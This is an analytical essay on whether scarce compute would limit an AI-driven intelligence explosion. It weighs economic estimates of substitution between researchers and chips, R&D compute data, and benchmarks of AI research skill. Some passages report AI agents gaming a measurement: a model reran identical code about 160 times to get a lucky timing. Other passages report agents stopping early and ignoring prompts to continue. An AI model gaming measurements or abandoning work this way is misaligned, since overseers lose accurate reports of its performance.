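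Four companies are too few to average out such problems. The standard errors in the table allow for errors that persist within a company, but that correction is usually reliable only with dozens of companies. The estimates also treat all employees as alike. On the Forum, Whitfill agreed that the estimates don't cover researchers who are much faster or more capable than today's, because no company could hire such people. He also agreed that σ may change over time, so an acceleration could begin and then fade as σ fell below 1.

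### If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

Whitfill and Wu's prices reflect cheaper chips but not better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. A commenter on the Forum raised Davidson's point that more efficient software also makes experiments cheaper. Whitfill agreed and saw that this undermined the raw-compute estimate too, because useful computation had become cheaper even faster than the paper assumed. He recalculated σ assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and got 0.89.

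The paper's check with adjusted compute prices gives the same figure. The paper calls that result qualitatively similar to the main estimate, but this overstates the similarity, because 2.58 is well above the dividing line of 1 and 0.89 is slightly below it.

However, the recalculation seems to overcorrect, because Whitfill adjusted the price of compute but not the quantity. If algorithms become twice as efficient, useful computation costs half as much, and each company's chips also supply twice as much of it. Adjusting both gives a σ of about 1.5, in a rough calculation that assumes steady trends in prices, compute per employee and efficiency. Raw compute would then still be a substitute for researchers, but a weaker one than in the main estimate.

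The commenter's point matters even more for what σ implies about an intelligence explosion. In the paper's model, algorithms improve at a speed of

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where A is the quality of algorithms, F is the combined input of labour and compute, λ discounts for duplicated work and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the speed of new ones. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms mean more labour. If σ is above 1, F then grows with A, and progress runs away if φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits F, and progress runs away only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant human workforce would then be enough for an explosion.

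That limit disappears if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for AI labour at the same rate. Both inputs then grow with A, so F does too, and an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, whatever σ is. Some commenters doubted that the two rates would match, since most experiments train models while AI researchers run on finished ones. Whitfill therefore analysed a model with separate efficiencies for experiments and cognitive labour. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing efficiency holds back the other, but an explosion still occurs if each meets the condition separately. He called this an update to his own view. In this model, whether the inputs are complements matters only if one efficiency meets the condition and the other doesn't.

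None of this helps if useful experiments have to get larger as the main model does, as Davidson's sceptic would argue. Whitfill suggested that a company could stop making its largest model more capable and run experiments at that level with less and less computing power. That would work for a while, provided the discoveries still applied when the company resumed building larger models.

### Measurements that would settle it

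Later papers have mostly assumed an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links algorithmic progress to compute investment in a way that rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves compute's other roles to future research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive.

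They would like AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute. Some teams would get twice the staff, some twice the compute, some both and some neither. Random allocation would remove the need to assume that companies minimise costs, and it would separate the effect of the inputs from everything else that changed over the decade. If σ is 1, the joint gain equals the product of the separate gains. A larger joint gain would mean the inputs are complements, and a smaller one would mean they are substitutes.

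Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, although the result would then apply only to the kinds of work AI systems can do. The two estimates differ on whether the need for experiment compute grows as models do, and a single trial couldn't settle that. Companies would have to repeat the trial with larger models, or test directly whether discoveries from small runs hold up in large ones. Ho and Whitfill propose such direct tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they note that checking a discovery at full scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

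The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. The answers would be enough to calculate σ, but only if they were very precise. The table shows how much faster progress would be with more researchers and the same compute, assuming that the two inputs have equal weights and that doubling both would double progress.

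| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

We can't learn much about σ from a manager's belief that twice the researchers would bring 40% more progress, because a slightly different guess would move the estimate of σ from one side of 1 to the other. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish between possible values of σ much better, but few managers have seen their team grow tenfold while using the same chips.

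## Where research compute goes and whether small experiments suffice

Final training runs seem to take up only a small part of AI companies' research compute, contrary to what Whitfill and Wu assumed.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its models cost about $500 million, a tenth of that total. The $5 billion is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips that year. It spent $3 billion on what it called training, $1.8 billion on serving customers, and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which raises the research cost to $2 billion. The $500 million covers the final run of each model that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. For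 GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, so even the highest figure leaves most of the budget for other work.

One company in one year could be unusual. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses actual usage records for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table adds Hugging Face's SmolLM3 for comparison.

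| Developer or model | Total | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% | 90% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12% | 88% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 18% | 82% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 23% | 77% |
| SmolLM3 | 0.44 million GPU-hours | 63% | 37% |

The company figures are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and without its video models the share falls to about 12%. "Everything else" includes experiments, but also generating training text, basic research and models the company never released. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

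### Why a large share does not prove scarcity

The split only compares two uses of chips, so it can't show whether another thousand chips would help a company more than another hundred researchers would. A company with chips to spare might also divide them the same way.

The share of compute spent on development can also grow for reasons unrelated to scarcity. In earlier work by Morrison's group, development took about half of the compute. The share has since risen to 82%, which Morrison and colleagues attribute to a longer production process. A model that only goes through pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, needs one major round of trials. Olmo 3 had at least six stages, each with its own data and settings to choose. Trials and failed runs took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining and more than 91% in every stage of post-training, where the final runs are short.

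A company that can copy what worked elsewhere should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, since its final training runs take a larger share of its research compute than OpenAI's do. Z.ai doesn't fit it, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to tell whether the pattern holds.

The split does show that companies can't relieve a compute shortage by shrinking their final training runs. If OpenAI had halved its final runs in 2024, it would have gained about 5% more compute for everything else. Redirecting all the chips that served its customers would have added 40%.

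The split also gives a rough idea of how many trials a company can run. OpenAI's other research used about nine times as much compute as its final runs. That is enough for nine trials per final run if a trial has to be as large as the final run to be informative, 90 if a tenth of the size is enough, and 9,000 if a thousandth is enough, as in Hugging Face's standard ablation. A company with hundreds of researchers would be desperately short of compute if it could run only nine trials, but with 9,000 it might well run out of good ideas first. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differed because they rested on different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful.

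### Whether small gains stay small

Some improvements save the same fraction of compute at every scale, so a small experiment can measure them, while others save a larger fraction as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much of the progress since 2012 came from each kind.

They trained two designs of neural network at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, which dominated language modelling before 2017, and the other was the transformer, which replaced it. For each they measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and fitted a curve:

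$$\text{loss} = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is training compute, 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below, and α measures how fast extra compute lowers the loss. A new method's advantage is the same at every scale if the method leaves α unchanged, but grows with scale if it raises α.

The fitted exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and a twenty-sixth to reach 4.4. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. At the paper's assumed 2025 frontier scale, the advantage would be several thousandfold.

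Most other improvements behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time. The model needed 17% more compute with an older activation function (the simple operation each artificial neuron applies to its input) and 44% more with an older way of encoding word order. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each training adjustment is, made less than 5% difference. A transformer with older versions of four components had almost the same α as the modern one, so these gains should be about as large in a big model as in a small one.

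For small models, all the improvements since 2012 that Gundlach and colleagues could measure or find in the literature together give less than a hundredfold gain, or at most about 1.5 times a year. At the frontier, they account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues read the frontier rate as 2.5 times a year. The exact frontier figure is unreliable because the largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure extends the curves to roughly a million times as much compute. In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues start from a lower total of 3,360-fold and change the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction. If the curves still have to match the measured loss at one point within the experiments, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times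 a year, which is still faster than the small-scale rate. Without that requirement, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

Researchers limited to small runs would have picked the transformer, which was already several times better at the smallest sizes. But they would have had no idea how much better it would become without comparing several sizes, which Gundlach and colleagues did in three days on eight old chips. Small experiments can therefore show that an improvement grows with scale, though they give only a vague idea of how large it will be.

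Even a series of small runs can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used one to work out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Their recipe put too much into the model, partly because the models they tested were small. The recipe was close to the best within the range they tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following it at the frontier wasted nearly nine tenths of the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the recipe in 2022. This correction and the transformer together account for 91% of the measured gain at the frontier, on a logarithmic scale.

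Small tests of separate components don't reliably predict their combined savings either. The four components tested together would have saved a factor of 3.43 if their individual gains multiplied, but they saved only a factor of 1.33. A company therefore has to test the combination as well as the parts.

Gundlach and colleagues studied only methods that became standard, so their study leaves out every idea that looked good in a small model and failed in a large one. Such failures made Hugging Face distrust its small trials, but nobody has published a count of them. Without that count, we can't say how many large experiments a company would avoid by relying on small ones.

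### Progress that depends on more training compute

If methods like the transformer help more at larger scale, some of the progress that seems to come from researchers actually comes from more compute. Suppose nobody discovers anything new, and companies keep training the same kind of transformer with more compute each year. By the paper's calculation, algorithmic efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

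A large workforce of AI researchers couldn't replace that part of progress if the supply of training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T)\times T$$

A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute. This limit differs from a shortage of experiments, because researchers could test every idea they had and still be unable to use the best ones.

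They also offer a less discouraging explanation for the historical pattern. Developers expected to have far more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work at larger scales and little reason to get the most out of a fixed amount. AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have different incentives and might find different methods. We can't tell from the record from 2012 to 2023 how many such methods exist, because training compute grew throughout.

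### A contest where experiments cost almost nothing

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. By March 2026, the record was under a minute and a half, or about 0.2 GPU-hours. A thousand such runs would use less compute than one of Hugging Face's standard ablations. Compute can hardly be limiting contestants, so their results give some idea of what skilled researchers can achieve when compute isn't scarce.

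Most of the contest's rapid progress came from catching up with existing techniques. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. That is about 6.5 times a year, far above the small-scale rate of 1.5. A METR researcher, with help from an AI coding tool, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, and adaptations of existing techniques made it another 3.0 times as fast. Ideas invented in the contest contributed a further 1.6 times over the 22 months, or about 1.3 times a year.

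The 700-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use for the longer period since GPT-2 in 2019 is a reduction in training time on fixed hardware. It comes from Whitfill's analysis, and METR notes that it includes getting more calculations per second out of the same chip, for instance by using less precise arithmetic. The number of calculations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Hans Gundlach's own analysis gives a similar yearly rate and puts the total fall in cost at about 75-fold. Measured by calculations needed, the contest's yearly rate of improvement is close to the small-scale rate of 1.5, which supports the finding that small models improve slowly.

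A company that is short of chips still benefits from using them more efficiently, because the same chips can then run more experiments. But software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

Some of the contest's ideas have worked at very different scales. Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), appeared in the third record and was later used to train Kimi K2, which has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the contest model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, studies of Muon at several scales found little change in α. Small experiments can therefore measure this kind of improvement well.

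AI systems had contributed little by April 2026. Four of the 77 records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. METR classified all four as shallow or moderate, meaning that they tuned settings or adapted known techniques, rather than as deep ideas or breakthroughs. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, a bug that people had missed.

METR doesn't conclude that AI ideas are shallower than human ones, because four records picked at random from recent human contributions would look much the same. The teams also didn't disclose how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. Nobody had publicly run agents on this kind of task with a large budget. In July, METR (2026) repeated that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes. Even so, experiments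 that need little compute had not been enough for AI systems to dominate the contest, so something else was limiting them, either their ability or how much anyone had tried.

### When the researchers run on chips too

AI models that do research use inference compute. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. No company has published the actual figures. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on inference for research is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

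Davidson's formula shows how a company should divide its chips. Count the labour of the human staff as 1, and let V be the labour the company would get if it ran AI researchers on all its research chips. If it gives them a share s of the chips, it has 1 + Vs units of labour and 1 − s units of experiment compute. With equal weights, the pace of research is highest when

$$\frac{1 + Vs}{1 - s} = V^{\sigma}$$

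If V is below 1, the company should use no AI researchers, because every chip is more useful for running experiments. If V is above 1, the best share of chips to use for AI researchers depends on σ. The table compares a σ of 1 with a σ of about 0.71 (ρ = −0.4). A pace of 1 is the pace when people do all the research and experiments get all the chips.

| V | Best share for AI researchers, σ = 1 | Pace | Best share for AI researchers, σ = 0.71 | Pace |
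|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 1.7 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50% | 5.1 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 16 | 12% | 3.6 |

When σ is 1 and V is 100, the company gives up half its experiments to have 50 times as much labour. The pace is then 5.1, but it would be 7.1 if running the AI researchers took no chips from experiments. When labour and experiments are complements (σ below 1), the company soon has all the AI researchers it can use. As they improve, it needs fewer chips to run them and should return the rest to experiments. If σ were 2, the best share of chips to spend on running AI researchers would instead rise to 90% at a V of 10 and 99% at a V of 100.

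The share of chips that companies use to run AI researchers could therefore become evidence about σ. OpenAI's hundredfold increase isn't yet good evidence, because the share should rise from nearly zero at any σ once AI systems become worth running. If the share later fell while the systems kept improving, that would suggest that compute and research labor are complements.

The two uses don't always compete for the same chips. The Olmo 3 team trained its models on Nvidia chips but used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips in a government supercomputer to generate much of the training text. A company could similarly run AI researchers on older chips that are poorly suited to training.

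Experiments are also becoming more like inference. To train a reasoning model, developers have it attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues found that generating these attempts took 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to that model. The chips that updated the parameters sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for the attempts to finish. Software that runs models more efficiently would help with such experiments as well as with running AI researchers. This partly answers the doubt, raised in the debate over Whitfill and Wu's paper, that compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers would become more efficient at the same rate, but only for this kind of training, which was a small part of Olmo 3's final compute.

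### How far a growing chip supply helps

Companies can add chips over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles about every seven months. In Davidson's formula, if a company's computing capacity grew at that rate, its maximum pace of progress would also rise 3.3-fold each year.

How much the new chips help again depends on the size of the smallest useful experiment. If that size stays the same, the company can run 3.3 times as many experiments each year as the year before, and more as its software improves. But the compute behind the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Gundlach and colleagues. If the compute for a useful experiment must grow that fast, the number the company can run falls by about a fifth each year, even with the new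 chips.

A leading company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025. Frontier companies still use a minority of the world's AI chips, so they can also grow by taking a larger share. Once they use most of the chips, Epoch AI argues, they can keep growing at the same rate only if the whole industry builds faster, and the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. More capable models may bring in revenue to pay for faster building, but power plants and data centres take time to build.

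AI labour can grow much more suddenly than experiment compute, because a new model can replace an old one on the same chips within days. If a new model gave a company ten times as much cognitive labour, the company's experiment compute would take about two years to grow tenfold at the present rate.

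## Tests of AI research skill and what they leave out

A high score on a test of research skill is often the first sign that a new model could supply much more cognitive labour. How much the score also reflects the need for chips depends on how much compute the test allows, how quickly an AI system finds out whether an idea worked, and who chose the research question.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compares AI agents (systems that carry out a long task with little supervision) with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a coding task that the company gives to every model it releases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers.

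| Test | Experiment compute | Feedback | Who set the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | A few chips, for hours | Automatic score | METR, which also set the measure of success |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Runs of a small model | Timing and correctness checks after each run | Anthropic, which also set the measure of success |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Hundreds of GPU-hours over six days | AI reviews of drafts, then a grade from experts | The papers' authors, but agents chose the data, methods and evidence |

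### Tasks with a quick and certain score

RE-Bench is now mostly of historical interest. By the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues could list several automatically scored tasks on which agents had beaten human experts, including training GPT-2-sized models.

In Anthropic's task, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run at about 3 times its original speed on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

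A shortage of chips would hardly affect this task. The model is small, so each attempt takes little compute, and the timing and the checks are enough to show whether it worked. Researchers don't have to repeat the result on a larger model, as they might with an idea for a frontier model, because the task is only about the small one.

The figure of 52 is also a poor guide to the speed of research. It measures how much faster the training code runs, which depends on how slow the code was at the start. If Anthropic had started with code twice as slow, the same final program would have scored 104. Code that already uses its chips well has far less room to improve, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup.

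The figures 52 and 4 both describe the code, so their ratio doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as fast as a person. We can't tell from them how long a person would need to reach 52, or whether anyone could.

If Claude could make every experiment in a company run 52 times as fast, which is a generous assumption, the effect would be like having 52 times the experiment compute. In Davidson's formula, with equal weights and the same staff, software progress would be 7.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 3.5 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. The comparison between models is more informative, as Anthropic also argues, and it shows that Claude became far better at this kind of optimisation in less than a year.

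Agents can also do well when they design the experiments themselves, if someone else supplies the measure of success. In another project from April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

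### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues used a much more open-ended measure of success. They worked with researchers who had two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first paper was about whether researchers can break a language model's "personas" down into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become unreliable because new data differ from the old. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

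For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credits for calls to AI models, a GPU budget and web access. An author of each paper then graded the agent's work as a conference submission.

The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 (reject), and the one on tables scored 1 (strong reject). The agents handled the engineering, debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and they started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests, mostly on synthetic or hand-picked data.

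The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before its original deadline, but it looked for no other approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The two agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The personas agent used just over a third of its model credits, and the other used about 40%. One of them declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

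### Why unspent budgets point to weak judgement

The agents stopped before reaching their limits, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference. The credits paid for model calls, so the unused credits alone show only that inference compute was plentiful. But Kirgis and colleagues also report that neither agent fully used its computing resources, and the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of data and experiments, which more chips wouldn't have fixed.

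OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed differently on the question about tables. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It used most of the money to try out ideas and began to scale up a candidate only when little was left. This run did hit its budget limit, but better planning would have left more money for the experiments that mattered.

Some of the early stopping may be a habit that better software could correct. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because each resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The paper also cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that several short sessions can produce better results than one long session on the same budget. The agents in the NeurIPS study could have passed their question to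 a new copy of themselves with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

A larger trial, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found little connection between compute used and results. Ten agents each had 1,000 GPU-hours to turn the same base model into a useful assistant, and people compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its assistant to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each.

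The ten agents ran on different models, so this doesn't show that a given agent gains nothing from more compute. The agents also shared 64 GPUs, which could supply about 9,200 GPU-hours in six days, less than their combined budget of 10,000, and they lost time waiting in queues. Unspent GPU-hours are therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement here than in the NeurIPS study, except for an agent that chose to stop after half a day.

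Two papers can show that capable agents can fail at open questions for reasons other than compute, but not how often this happens. Kirgis and colleagues made only five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some core team members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was near. The study also didn't test the same agent with different GPU budgets, so it can't measure the effect of adding more chips.

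Such failures may matter less than they seem to if Anthropic is right that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. But even routine work involves deciding which runs should get chips, and agents can be bad at that too.

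### When busy chips do useless work

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measures how much GPU time agents waste on nine research tasks. The team built a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs at their original speed, to make hundreds of trials affordable.

In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had four GPUs and had to decide which of nine optimisers met a rule on speed and loss. Eight could be ruled out within their first half-hour of training. A careful engineer would have stopped those runs and finished in 4 hours, but Claude completed all fifty available training runs, which took 19 hours. Its answer was correct, so it would have received full marks on a test that scored only the answer.

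Eight models working without help used an average of 52% of their GPU time for necessary work and 22% for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents waste time, so these rates aren't typical of AI research. The results still show that poor judgement can look like a shortage of compute. In the optimiser task, for example, the GPUs were busy 93% of the time, and a manager who saw only that figure might have ordered more GPUs.

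Telling the agents to keep every GPU busy made them do more unnecessary work. They did better when they first wrote a plan, including which early results would make other runs pointless, and ordinary code carried it out. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the extra time. A company that wasted chips this way could therefore speed up its research without new hardware or a more skilled model.

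### Judgement measured in GPU-hours

Better judgement can also mean choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much experiment compute this saves. The AI system under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each run can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that the AI system reaches in 20, the system has a compute multiplier of 2.

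The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. One likely reason is that scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final score many hours earlier.

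In Davidson's formula, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times the experiment compute. With equal weights, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, whether ρ is 0 or −0.4. Employing 2.3 times as many researchers would give the same speedup, but if ρ is negative, only better judgement would also raise the ceiling on progress. That makes judgement especially valuable to a company short of chips.

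It's less clear that the multiplier would be as large in a company. Jaffe and Sherburn measured time saved when experiments ran one after another on a single chip. Researchers working this way can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, which they can't do when they run everything at once on a large cluster. Scoring on these tasks also usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random noise.

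When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The drops aren't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline did have the scores. But the drops fit the NeurIPS study, where agents also had to judge the quality of their own work.

More inference compute might also improve judgement. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient, and each run cost 53% more. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. If the gain is real, the extra thinking is poor value on these tasks, where the chip time for a whole run costs about $100. It could be excellent value for an experiment on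 thousands of chips, because its cost wouldn't grow with the size of the experiment.

### How a test without judgement can mislead

A company that relies on a test like Anthropic's training-code task could make two mistakes. It might expect a high-scoring model to speed up research, see little change because the model chooses experiments badly, and blame a shortage of chips. It might also fail to foresee a later speedup on the same chips, because the model's successor could choose much better experiments without scoring much higher on the task.

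Anthropic has used its researchers' real work sessions to test whether Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

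Using more copies of a model doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. In *rTaste* (2026), a model proposed five small experiments and forecast their results before running them, once as a single researcher and once as a team. The team's proposals were not measurably better on average. This matters because a large AI workforce would have to choose better experiments, as well as more of them, to get around a compute shortage.

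AI companies still seem to leave the largest decisions to people. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier developers, which found no evidence that any of the developers relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. Human judgement can therefore make up for some of what the agents lack, as long as people have time to direct all the work agents can now do.

A test that separates the effects of weak judgement and scarce compute would have to vary both. TasteVal's main comparison changes who picks the experiments but keeps the GPU budget fixed. A full test would also give the same researcher several budgets. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents optimise AI infrastructure, compares long runs with short ones. But its GPU budget depends on run length, so an agent with fewer GPU-hours also has less time to think, and the comparison can't isolate the effect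 of compute.

TasteVal does hint at what such a test might find. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. A researcher with poor judgement runs out of useful experiments before running out of compute. A researcher whose judgement improves gets more from each GPU-hour but also has more experiments worth running, so a compute shortage that didn't matter before could begin to limit progress.

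## Claude Mythos Preview and the step from productivity to progress

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview, which had passed nearly all its research tests, could also speed up AI progress. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. In the model's system card, a developer's report on how it tested a new model, Anthropic explained why it had concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one. It was less confident of this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

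### Research tests that had become too easy

Anthropic had used its automated research tasks to rule out danger, since a model that failed them presumably couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview reached the scores that Anthropic equates with four and eight hours of expert work on every task that had them, and the 40-hour score on two tasks out of three. In one task, its best attempt made a program for AI chips run 399 times as fast, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved a 190-fold speedup with the usual software around it and a 427-fold speedup with experimental software, so on this task the experimental software had helped more than the newer model did.

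Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its experience using the model at work. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the surrounding software. The weaknesses they reported included research taste, checking its own work, and managing a vague task for a week. In one case, after it finished speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement.

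An outside group gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model found four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They said the model missed the fifth because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and had a time limit that restricted the number of experiments. We can't tell from this result how much each of these mattered.

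### Four times the productivity and less than twice the progress

Anthropic also polled technical staff on Slack about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. Staff chose from a fixed list of answers, and the 130 responses varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described the poll as informal and opt-in, and said quick reactions to such a question were unlikely to produce reliable figures.

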